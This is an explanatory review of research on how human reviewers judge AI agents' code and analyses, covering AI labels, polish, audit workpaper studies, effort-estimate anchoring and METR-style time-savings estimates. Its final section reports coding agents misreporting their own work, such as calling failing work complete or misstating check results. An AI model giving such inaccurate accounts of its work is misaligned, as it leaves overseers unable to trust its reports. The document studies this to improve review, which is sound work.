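Reviewers report a large penalty for AI-written changes when asked about them directly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (both Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) give figures for 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Their recruitment, response counts and participant breakdown are identical, so the two papers report one survey and don't independently confirm each other. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI.

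| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks approval if a doubt can't be resolved in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Likely to accept a restructuring of code without further explanation if automated tests pass | 52.3% | 19.7% |

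Overall, 64.9% of respondents trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. Respondents were also less willing to accept routine work from an AI. If automated tests passed, 85.4% would probably accept a human's documentation update without further explanation, compared with 66.9% for an AI's.

Neither years of software development nor years of code review reliably predicted who trusted AI-written changes less. In the paper on review cost, the correlation between review experience and the drop in willingness to accept a change was 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.17. This null result is more informative than the one at Microsoft, because even a correlation of 0.17 would mean experience explained only about 3% of the variation between respondents. However, the result covers only years of experience,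 because nobody tested what respondents knew about the code they review.

The size of the reported penalty is less certain. On the questions about accepting changes, respondents always answered for human-written code first, so they could see that the researchers wanted a comparison. The requests also differed slightly, because the one in the AI version was for additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps between the two sets of answers as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

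A survey also can't show how people would treat identical code with and without an AI label. The engineers at Microsoft rated code no lower when it carried an AI label, and in an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers, the label had no clear effect on which revisions the developers accepted. Both results could be consistent with the survey's, because a respondent who thinks of AI-written changes in general probably remembers large, poorly explained ones from people who couldn't answer questions about them. Lower trust in those changes may be justified. The experiments held the code constant, so they tested the effect of the label alone.

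With rank, self-reports seem to err in the opposite direction, by understating the cue's influence. About 60% of the students in Yabesi and colleagues' study said that the author's experience didn't influence their verdict. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which every programmer looked at the author's picture but only 2% reported doing so. Reviewers may find it easier to say that they are strict with AI than to admit that they look at who wrote the code. This is only a guess, since the figures come from different groups, but the possibility is a good reason not to choose reviewers by asking them which cues affect them.

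### When an AI label is relevant

An AI label is relevant if agents make different mistakes from people. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 40.5% of respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve said the changes missed the project's context or constraints. Other common complaints were code that looks right but isn't (29.1%), needless complexity or duplication (27.2%), and changes too large to review comfortably (26.6%). The survey recorded reviewers' beliefs and didn't measure how often agents make these mistakes.

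Suppose the beliefs are correct, and 20% of agents' changes have a hollow double-charge test, compared with 5% of people's (the numbers are invented). A hollow test only retries charges that the bank has declined. The table shows the chance that the test is hollow after a reviewer has looked for the problem and found nothing.

| Review of the test | Agent's change | Person's change |
|---|---|---|
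| None | 20% | 5% |
| Quick look that misses half of hollow tests | 11% | 3% |
| Careful reading that misses 1 in 50 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Like an author's rank, an AI label should affect what the reviewer checks, but it hardly matters after a careful review, so two identical changes that have passed the same thorough checks should get the same rating. A reviewer who has time only for a quick look has some reason to stay more worried about an agent's change than about a person's.

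Survey respondents say they do something like this. They reported using about the same number of checking methods for AI-written changes (2.9) as for human-written ones (3.0), but the mix differed. For AI-written changes, they relied less on trusting the author's reasoning and asking for clarification, and more on inspecting or running tests. They also gave higher priority to running the code themselves. They were more willing to block AI-written changes too, but this is harder to assess because it depends on how much doubt remained after their checks.

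Expertise could help reviewers make better use of an AI label, though none of these experiments tested this. A reviewer who knows how agents tend to write hollow tests can check for them when a change is labeled as AI-written. A reviewer without that knowledge can only be more suspicious in general, and may reject sound changes while still missing the hollow tests.

When agents write all of a team's changes, every change has the same AI label, so the label can't help reviewers tell good changes from bad ones. The person instructing the agent still varies. In the survey on trust and evidence, 57.5% of respondents said this person's expertise influenced their initial trust in an AI-written change, while 32.3% said the same of the AI tool's reputation. Job titles could therefore still influence reviewers when agents write the code, although nobody has yet repeated the Microsoft experiment with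 an agent as the author and an engineer instructing it.

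## How reviewers respond to work that looks finished

The agent under review produces both the work and its presentation, including the summary, headings, code comments and neatly captioned charts, whereas a job title or an AI label comes from outside the work.

Presentation is sometimes a relevant cue. A person needs time to write a tidy analysis with every section filled in, and someone who takes that time has probably checked the numbers too. But an agent can produce the tidy version with almost no extra work, whether or not the analysis is sound. The figures below are invented.

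| Who did the analysis | Sound work that looks finished | Flawed work that looks finished | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| An agent | 95% | 95% | 1 |

If half of all analyses are sound, a finished look raises the probability that a person's analysis is sound to 67% but leaves the agent's at 50%. A reviewer who learned on colleagues' work and still treats a finished look as a sign of soundness will overrate the agent's analysis by 17 percentage points. Long experience could make this worse, because most of it came from reviewing people's work.

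Good presentation can also help reviewers find the evidence. A study showing that presentation affects reviewers is therefore evidence of a mistake only if their judgement also got worse or the presentation contained no useful information.

### Auditors and their workpapers

Audit firms have long relied on reviewers who judge work from an account written by the person who did it. A junior auditor, the preparer, examines the client and records the evidence and a conclusion in files called workpapers, which a more senior auditor then reviews.

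The preparer's conclusion can affect both the preparer's memory of the evidence and the reviewer's decision. *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998) reports two experiments in which auditors judged whether a client could stay in business. Audit seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognised, and the order in which they arranged the evidence affected the decisions of the partners who read it. Ricchiute (1999), in *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation*, studied the same sequence, from the senior's decision to the working papers to the partner's decision. Partners hold the highest rank in an audit firm, so rank evidently doesn't stop reviewers from being influenced by how a subordinate arranges a file.

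Task-specific experience did better in an experiment reported in *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability*. Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis paired 54 preparers with 54 reviewers and gave them a case based on a real company that had suffered a fraud. The preparers assessed how well the company's management and procedures could prevent fraud, and wrote this up in one of three randomly assigned formats. Some recorded evidence for their conclusion, some recorded the main strengths and weaknesses, and some listed strengths and weaknesses separately for each component of the company's controls.

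Preparers and reviewers then rated four weaknesses that experts considered serious. The scale ran from 1 (very likely to be a problem) to 10 (very unlikely), so high ratings were mistakes.

| Format | Facts recorded (favourable ones) | Preparers' rating | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the conclusion | 21.0 (7.9) | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| Main strengths and weaknesses | 27.9 (14.6) | 3.94 | 3.92 |
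| Component by component | 51.9 (33.4) | 5.61 | 4.60 |

Preparers who worked through every component produced the most thorough write-ups but made the worst judgements. They recorded about twice as many facts as the others, most of them favourable, and took the weaknesses less seriously. This looks like dilution, although the favourable facts were relevant to the client's controls in general.

Reviewers could read the client's details as well as the write-up and the preparer's ratings, and on average they corrected more than half of the error. The correction came mainly from reviewers with more experience reviewing this kind of assessment. Agoglia and colleagues split the reviewers of component write-ups at the median level of experience, and the more experienced half gave an average rating of 3.79, compared with 5.03 for the less experienced half. Reviewers of the other two formats averaged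 about 4.0, so component write-ups shifted the less experienced half by about a point and the more experienced half hardly at all. This comparison is rough because the 4.0 average includes reviewers of all experience levels.

The interaction was significant against both of the other formats (p = 0.024 and 0.029). This test measured how far reviewers moved away from the preparer, so a reviewer who contradicted everybody would also score well. But a second analysis, which measured distance from the experts' ratings, gave similar results (p = 0.035 and 0.056). The main weaknesses are that reviewers rated their own experience and that only about 18 of them saw each format. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that task-specific experience protects reviewers from being influenced by the form of a write-up, and it is consistent with the Dutch experiment on doctors who knew the discriminating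 features of a disease.

### When reviewers notice the slant

Preparers sometimes slant a file to suit their conclusion or their reviewer, which accounting researchers call stylization. *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented* (Tan and Yip-Ow, 2001) reports an experiment in which auditors read a preparer's memo concluding either that a client's major customer would pay its debt or that it wouldn't. Some auditors read a neutral memo, and others read one that emphasized the evidence for the conclusion and downplayed the evidence against it. The auditors relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

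That is a sensible reaction, since a slanted memo is a poorer guide to the evidence. It also means a wrong conclusion does more damage in a neutral memo than in an obviously one-sided one. If the finding carries over to agents, reviewers would trust an even-toned report that lists a few limitations more than a promotional one, even when both reach the same wrong answer.

Senior reviewers are not reliably better at finding errors in a tailored file. *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers* (Tan and Trotman, 2003) tested whether reviewers could find errors in the conclusion and in the documentation. Detection depended on which kind of error the preparer had focused on avoiding, the reviewer's rank, and how sensitive the reviewer was to stylization (tailoring). Experienced reviewers have mental templates of what a file should contain, which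 helped in some combinations of these factors and hindered in others. Reviewers with a template presumably notice more easily when a usual item is missing, but they could also be reassured when everything is in its usual place.

Reviewers may also underestimate how much preparers tailor work to them. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that reviewers tailored their own work to their own reviewers, but weaker awareness that preparers did the same for them.

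Knowing that a preparer is biased can make reviewers more susceptible to the preparer's judgement. In *How Audit Reviewers Respond to an Audit Preparer's Affective Bias*, Frank and Hoffman (2015) studied experienced reviewers whose preparer seemed to like or dislike the client's controller, the manager in charge of its accounts. The reviewers had to decide on a write-down, a reduction in the recorded value of an asset. According to the finance magazine CFO, the preparer's judgement significantly influenced reviewers who knew about these feelings, unlike those who saw the same judgement and evidence but didn't know about the feelings. Salisbury (2015), in a press report on the experiment, adds that reviewers who heard the client was pleasant wanted an even lower write-down than the preparer had recommended, and those who heard it was very unpleasant wanted a much higher one.

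Frank and Hoffman explain this as an ironic rebound, in which the effort to ignore something keeps it in mind. If reviewers really went past the preparer's recommendation, a simpler explanation may be that the description of the client affected them directly, as it did the junior auditors in Bhattacharjee and Moreno's experiment. Reviewers may also have thought that a pleasant controller was more likely to be honest. Whichever explanation is right, Frank and Hoffman's experiment counts against relying on a warning to protect experienced reviewers. It doesn't show whether less experienced reviewers would have shifted their judgments further.

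In Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don't Make Up for Personal Biases*, Hoffman advises reviewers to ask what the preparer would have concluded from the workpapers alone. Reviewers can answer that question from the evidence, which makes it easier to act on than an instruction to be less biased.

### Comments and complexity in code

Comments are the most obvious form of presentation in code, since they explain in ordinary language what the code is supposed to do but have no effect when it runs. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 programmers to solve a short JavaScript problem alone, then showed them an AI-written solution and let them revise their own. Half the AI solutions had comments. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the final code matched the AI's, ignoring comments.

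Programmers adopted more of the AI's code when it had comments, by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.027), and expertise did not significantly change that effect. Li and colleagues conclude that comments increase adoption whatever a programmer's expertise, but their estimate of expertise's influence is imprecise. The effect of comments changed by an estimated −0.015 for each standard deviation of expertise, and the p-value of 0.92 implies a margin of error of about 0.30. One standard deviation more expertise could therefore nearly eliminate the effect or nearly double it.

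The sample also contained few people an organisation would hire as expert reviewers. Half had programmed for three years or less, and the expertise score came from participants' own answers about their experience, JavaScript and the data structure in the problem.

Adopting the code wasn't a mistake either, because every AI solution was correct. The comments may have helped people understand a good answer. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with faulty code to see whether experts become more selective. They also cite a more worrying finding by Börstler and Paech that the presence of comments made code seem more readable to programmers, whatever the comments' quality. In the payments change, a comment such as "safe to retry: reuses the key" might reassure an engineer even if the line below it creates a new key.

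Complexity can have a similar effect by making the evidence harder to read. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review code changes that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. The code was simple or complex, the revision was labeled as coming from a human or an AI, and some revisions were wrong. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no clear effect on its own and didn't change the effect of complexity.

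Complexity is a relevant cue because complicated code leaves more room for mistakes. A reviewer who can't follow the code should therefore be slower to accept a revision. But Singh and colleagues suspected that the extra mental load would make reviewers rely more on rules of thumb and whatever suggestion was already in front of them.

Reviewers may accept more incorrect revisions because they have become more lenient or because they have become worse at telling right from wrong. Suppose they accept 80% of correct revisions and 30% of incorrect ones when the code is simple. Rates of 90% and 45% on complex code would suggest more leniency, while 70% and 45% would suggest worse judgment. Expertise should help more with the second problem, because someone who knows the code well finds it less complex, but this is a guess because the results don't separate experts from novices.

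A finished review can also affect where people look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a review already written by a language model. Those who started from the model's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but they did not find more of the serious ones or save time.

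### A complete notebook with a circular answer

The most direct evidence on agents comes from Ma and colleagues, who asked 20 participants to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't show who had left. The agent's usual solution was circular. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. The model's predictions would match the label almost every time because the model would be recovering the agent's own rule. The notebook would still look complete, with working code, charts and a high accuracy score.

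The researchers scored each notebook for completeness and for validity, meaning whether the analysis made sense. They also asked participants about their own models, including how the missing label had been filled in and whether the result was circular. They classified participants as experts or novices based on their answers about their data-science experience.

| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
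| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Models with the circular flaw | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example results | 2 | 6 |

Experts understood their work better than novices on average, but three of the eight experts scored zero. Other experts had the highest scores in the study, and no novice scored above 60%. With so few people, the 29-point gap in understanding has a margin of error of more than 30 points, and the gap in how often the circular flaw appeared is even less certain.

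None of the 11 people whose models had the flaw noticed it. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, noticed or deliberately avoided it. The experts who understood little had left nearly everything to the agent. One of them handed the work to three subagents, chose not to look at the intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reading the final output.

Four experts explored the data before asking for a model, broke the task into steps, told the agent which method to use and challenged what it produced. One started with the simplest available signal to keep track of what was going on. These four averaged 16% for completeness, against 79% for participants who skimmed the agent's output, so a manager comparing the notebooks by appearance would have ranked the most careful people last.

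These participants steered the agent themselves, so they were not independent reviewers, and half an hour was too short for anyone to finish properly. However, developers commonly review the work of agents they have steered. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that, in the public projects they analysed, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

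A later part of the study by Ma and colleagues is closer to ordinary review. The same 20 people, now without AI, evaluated a notebook that addressed a different question and contained planted errors. More than half of them caught most errors that were visible in the text, and 70% noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use the tool being studied. But almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a statement with the evidence for it. For example, all 20 people, including the eight experts, missed that one passage explained what a negative correlation would mean although the correlations were practically zero (such as −0.005).

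The study shows that experts can miss a mistake in well-written text. But every participant saw the same polished material, so the study can't show how much the polish contributed. A proper test would give half the participants a rough version with the same errors.

### Two papers that experts rejected

Experts rejected agents' finished work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers. An author of each original study then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference. The agents' papers received 2 and 1 out of 6.

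The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which helped them spot weaknesses in the agents' work. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain kind of change in data from inside a model and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. The reviewer called this "proof by example". The reviewer of the other paper thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it tested.

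The automatic reviewers that the agents consulted during their work had raised many of the same objections. But they listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. In these two cases, the experts' advantage was mainly in judging which faults mattered.

The study is weak evidence that experts aren't swayed by polish, because these papers weren't very polished. Both reviewers complained about the writing, even after the researchers had asked for a clearer version. The reviewers may also have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own favourite approaches. Kirgis and colleagues point out that two bad papers aren't enough to tell whether the automatic reviewers were recognising quality or rejecting everything. The same is true of the two human reviewers.

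### Knowing the subject and engaging with the work

Expertise could protect a reviewer in two ways, which these studies often mix together. One is knowledge of what a sound answer requires, such as a label that isn't derived from the variables used to predict it. The other is engagement, which means working through the evidence instead of reading the author's account of it. Four participants in the study by Ma and colleagues illustrate the combinations of knowledge and engagement.

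| | Left most of the work to the agent | Worked through it with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Used three subagents and never reviewed the result | 100% for understanding, 12.5% for completeness |
| Novice | 0% for understanding, 100% for completeness | Built almost nothing and understood little of the method |

Across all participants, those who stayed more involved tended to understand more (a correlation of 0.73). Involvement may not have caused the understanding, since people who already know a subject find it easier to get involved. One novice spent the session asking the agent sensible questions but couldn't recall the details afterwards.

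The experiment by Agoglia and colleagues is better evidence that knowledge can help by itself. All their reviewers had to work through the same case, and the researchers report that differences in effort didn't significantly affect the findings. The Dutch doctors who knew more about look-alike diseases also resisted being misled by an earlier case, while spending about as much time on each patient as the others. But in both experiments, the task made everyone look at the evidence. A reviewer of an agent's work can approve it after reading only the summary, which gives them little evidence to apply their knowledge to.

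Reviewers also need to do more than pay attention. Two novices in the agent study read the output closely, one of them line by line, and both ended with validity scores of 38%. The developers who started from an automatic review also worked actively, but mostly in the places it had mentioned. The four successful experts all chose the steps and the questions themselves. Some code reviewers say they do something similar. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents were more likely to rewrite part of the code themselves when checking difficult logic in an AI-written change than in a human-written one.

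For the payments change, engagement might mean tracing one timed-out charge through the code to see which key the retry uses. An engineer who has never heard of idempotency keys could trace that charge for an hour without recognising the fault, while someone who knows them well could still miss it by reading only the comment above the line.

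## Claims about hours saved and checks performed

The page for the payments change makes two claims about effort. A reviewer can compare the claim about checking every caller with the transcript, but can only compare the 40-hour figure with another estimate. Software engineers have had to make such estimates for decades, and researchers have tested how easily irrelevant information changes them.

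### Padded specifications and customers' guesses

Engineers usually estimate the effort a project will take from a specification of what the software must do. In *The Impact of Irrelevant Information on Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2008) ran three experiments in which software professionals read the same requirements with or without extra text irrelevant to the effort. The extra text raised estimates in all three, and the professionals seemed unaware of its influence.

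*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) reports one such experiment, in which the average estimate was 20 hours without the extra text and 39 hours with it. Layout alone could also affect estimates. Software engineering students estimated 117 hours from a one-page specification and 173 hours from the same words spread over seven pages.

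The estimators seem to have taken the extra text as a sign of a bigger system, which is a fair guess in ordinary work because bigger systems usually need longer specifications. The text didn't dilute their estimates the way irrelevant details diluted auditors' judgements.

Jørgensen also describes an experiment in which professionals read that a customer thought either 50 or 1,000 hours would be reasonable for the work. They were warned that the customer knew very little about the work and told to ignore the figure. They estimated 99 hours on average after the low figure and 555 after the high one, an anchoring index of 0.48. Professionals who saw no figure estimated 456 hours. Most participants said the customer's figure hadn't affected them at all.

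Gren and Berntsson Svensson (2021), in *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?*, tested whether people can ignore part of a specification. Students who read four requirements estimated that building them would take 4.4 weeks on average, and students who read five estimated 5.9. Others read all five with a note saying not to build the fifth. They should have estimated about 4.4 weeks, but they estimated 9.4, far more than the students who had to build all five.

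Such an odd result suggests that the note confused people. Shape of Code's *Estimation experiments* (2022), a sceptical reanalysis, questions how anyone should interpret a task that comes with an instruction to ignore it. Gren and Berntsson Svensson partly answer this objection with a study of 27 practitioners, whose teams estimated work from their own backlogs (lists of planned work). The companies labelled some items as out of scope in their usual way. These items still raised estimates, though less than the note had among students. Some of the practitioners had worked in software for 15 or 20 years. Their experience may have reduced the effect, but so may their familiarity with the projects, and the study can't separate the two.

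### Forty-six companies, five projects

People in laboratory experiments have little time and nothing at stake. For *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) therefore paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. The companies received about $1,500 on average, had to use estimators with experience of similar projects, and didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers randomly gave each company either the original specification or an altered one.

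The medians below come from Jørgensen's slides. Each row is a different project.

| Alteration | Original specification | Altered specification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 330 hours | 295 hours | −11% |
| Client's unrealistically low budget | 956 hours | 724 hours | −24% |
| Client expects the system within three weeks | 214 hours | 142 hours | −34% |

A fourth change, a note that the old system had taken little effort, also lowered the median. In the published paper, only the three-week schedule had a statistically significant effect, although the earlier slides describe the budget's effect as significant too. A tight schedule should, if anything, increase the work because people have to coordinate more, but some companies may have inferred that a client in such a hurry wanted something simpler.

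The schedule had almost as large an effect as similar information had in the laboratory, while the other three effects were much smaller. Aranda (2011), who had run one of the laboratory experiments, commented that most of the effects seemed to be present in the field but were often too weak to reach significance. The companies' estimates also varied widely, from 17 to 1,160 hours for the project with the tight schedule. With only about 23 companies per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

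Jørgensen's slides suggest that more time and expertise reduce the effect of a specification's length, and perhaps remove it. This fits the idea that expertise protects estimators, but the companies differed from laboratory participants in time, pay and working methods as well as experience, and no novices estimated the same projects under the same conditions. In Aranda and Easterbrook's earlier laboratory experiment, which Gren and Berntsson Svensson describe, experience with cost estimates could not explain the results, but studies of that kind had only around 20 participants.

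Jørgensen and Grimstad report in *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort* that wholly irrelevant information lost most of its influence in the field, but information that mattered to the project and was misleading about the effort could still have a large effect. The 40-hour line is irrelevant to whether a customer could pay twice, but it is relevant and possibly misleading for someone who wants to know how much work the agent saved. The field experiment suggests that experienced people remain vulnerable to relevant but misleading information.

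### What reduced the influence

Jørgensen and Grimstad (2008), in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort*, conclude that the only really effective remedy is for estimators never to see irrelevant or misleading information. Formal estimation models, closer analysis of the specification and better selection of estimators all reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it. Jørgensen's advice on selection includes excluding anyone who already knows what result the client wants, so the benefit of better selection isn't clearly evidence that expertise protects estimators.

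Warnings failed in the anchoring replications, but training software developers about bias worked better. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) asked 410 developers how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project. Before answering, some had to say whether the figure was above 1, and others whether it was below 200.

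| Developers | Median after "above 1?" | Median after "below 200?" | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10 lines | 100 lines | 0.45 |
| Workshop on cognitive biases | 10 lines | 30 lines | 0.10 |

The workshop lasted two to three hours and took place immediately before the test. It covered anchoring, so participants may have recognised what the question was for. The researchers also compared them with developers from an earlier series of experiments instead of assigning the workshop at random. The result is still the best evidence here that knowing about a bias can reduce it, though nobody tested whether the effect lasted.

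### How agents' work becomes hours

A figure such as 40 hours can now come from an AI model that reads an agent's work and estimates how long a person would have needed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, described one method in February 2026. It used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had worked with the coding agent Claude Code in January. One language model condensed each transcript. Another then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful parts without AI. METR compared this estimate with the time the person had actually spent, which it approximated by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message:

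time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

If the payments change took three hours with the agent, an estimate of 40 hours gives a factor of about 13, and an estimate of 12 hours gives a factor of 4. The factors for METR's staff ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

METR compared the model's time estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two to three. The model's estimate was higher in most cases. If a 40-hour estimate is off by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from about 13 to 120 hours. The human figures were also guesses, since nobody had done the tasks without AI.

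METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on productivity gains, partly because people use agents for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. One staff member estimated times for eight pull requests and said the equivalent of 3.5 of them were work of this kind. These made up about 47% of the time that person's work was estimated to take without AI.

Anthropic compared estimated with recorded times for 1,000 open-source software tasks on which developers had both estimated and tracked their hours. On a logarithmic scale, the developers' estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual times, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation and Claude's for about 21%. The comparison favoured the developers, who knew the code, while Claude saw only each task's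 title and description.

Claude's time estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. If newer models share this tendency, small jobs will look more impressive than they should. Anthropic applied the method to 100,000 conversations and estimated that AI cut task time by about 80%, but this left out any time people spent checking or finishing the work elsewhere, such as reviewing an agent's change.

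The research group Epoch AI adapted METR's method to 7,524 pull requests in the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated the hours for each one. Their estimates ranked the changes similarly, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The same change could therefore be labeled as 16 hours or 40, depending on which model made the estimate.

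Epoch AI estimated that on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, 41 core contributors did work that would have taken them more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. These estimates, too, are only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### Cues that influence the estimate

Cues can also affect the models that produce these estimates. METR's instructions tell the model to count a request as successful if the user approved the result or moved on, but people also move on when they give up or haven't noticed a fault. METR acknowledges that its model tends to rate work as successful when the user quits without complaining, and that it misses cases in which a later session undoes or repeats the work. If an engineer accepts the faulty retry logic and starts another task, the method credits the agent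 with the hours a person would have needed to write it properly.

How the agent presents its work can also influence the estimate. METR's model reads a summary of what the agent did, apart from any code changes, and is instructed not to count a task as failed just because the full output is missing. Epoch AI's models read the title and description of each pull request, which the agent may have written. A reviewer who sees a confident summary next to a high hour figure may therefore think two sources agree, when the figure is partly based on the summary.

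Needless code could also raise the figure. Epoch AI asks the models how long an engineer would need to reproduce the exact change. It warns them not to judge by length alone, but an engineer working by hand might have solved the problem with half the code. Reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues often complained about unnecessary complexity and duplication in AI-written changes, and this method could count the time needed to reproduce those faults as time saved.

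### What people believe about time saved

People who use an agent can also misjudge how much time it saves. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, a gap of about 40 percentage points. That gap is the trial's lasting result, since the slowdown itself no longer applies to today's far more capable agents. METR has since said that its trial design may understate the benefits of AI, because developers worked on one issue at a time. In the 2026 transcripts, the staff member with the highest savings factor usually had more than two agents running at once.

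METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what they would have produced without AI, depending on the question. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff gave lower estimates because they know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, and correct for it. They may also correct too much, or do work in which AI helps less. Nobody measured the respondents' actual gains, so the survey shows that people who know about the bias give lower estimates, but not that their estimates are more accurate.

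Familiarity with AI didn't seem to help in a larger experiment. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), some of the 1,237 participants predicted how long simple tasks would take and others did them. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. How often people used AI did not predict the size of their error. AI made the tasks feel easier, and the researchers suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time. The tasks were short, such as naming Olympic medallists, so the results are weak evidence of how much time agents save on a long programming job.

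### Does longer work look better?

Besides influencing other estimates of hours, the hour figure could make the work itself look better. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic, a habit of judging quality by the effort that went into something. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) found that people rated a poem, a painting and a suit of armour more highly when they believed that each had taken longer to make. The effect was stronger when quality was hard to judge.

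That last finding suggests expertise might protect reviewers, since experts should find quality easier to judge. But in the painting experiment, self-described art experts were susceptible too. Describing oneself as an expert is a weak test of task-specific knowledge, however. The basic effect is also less certain than it once seemed, because Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) reported mixed results when they repeated the poem and painting experiments in *The Effort Heuristic Revisited*.

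Waiting for a language model can have a similar effect. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 crowdworkers help from the same model but delayed the start of its answers by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. The delay had no significant effect on how much they trusted the information. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

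The delay was artificial, so it contained no information about quality. In ordinary use, some models do give better answers when they take longer, so the participants' inference is understandable. Tan and colleagues did not test whether people who knew the subject reacted differently. No study cited here gives experts and non-experts the same agent's work with and without a claim about hours.

### From 12 hours to 26

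Suppose an engineer reads the payments change without the line about 40 hours and estimates that a person would have needed 12 hours. After seeing the line, the engineer raises the estimate to 26. These figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the work took three hours with the agent.

| | Hours without AI | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's blind estimate | 12 | 4.0 |
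| Estimate after seeing the claim | 26 | 8.7 |
| The claim | 40 | 13.3 |

The engineer has moved (26 − 12) / (40 − 12) = 0.5 of the way towards the claim. This is the weight of advice from the pathology experiment, and 0.5 would be about right if the source of the claim were independent and as accurate as the engineer. But if the source usually doubles the true figure, the engineer should treat the claim as 20 hours. Averaging 12 and 20 gives 16, a weight of only 0.14. Someone who has built several retry systems might reasonably give the claim even less weight.

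A manager who asks the engineer to confirm the savings will hear a factor of 8.7 instead of 4, and may take that figure as independent support for the claim. Having the engineer estimate the savings before seeing the claim would avoid this.

The claim could also raise the engineer's opinion of the code, even though the claim is irrelevant to whether the retry logic is sound. A study of whether expertise protects reviewers here would have to measure the claim's effect on both their estimates of hours and their opinions of the code, because an expert could resist the claim when estimating hours and still think better of the code.

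### What agents say they checked

Claims about checks are easier to test because the agent's software keeps a log. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the log shows what happened in a session but not whether the work succeeded.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the session records that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The table shows the most relevant kinds of mistake, some of which overlap.

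| Problem | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|
| Called the work complete or correct when a required part was missing or failing | 32.4% |
| Promised behaviour that the code didn't provide under some condition | 20.9% |
| Treated a real step or narrow check as proof of a wider result | 16.5% |
| Misreported the result of a check | 6.2% |
| Misreported whether or when an action happened, or what it changed | 3.8% |

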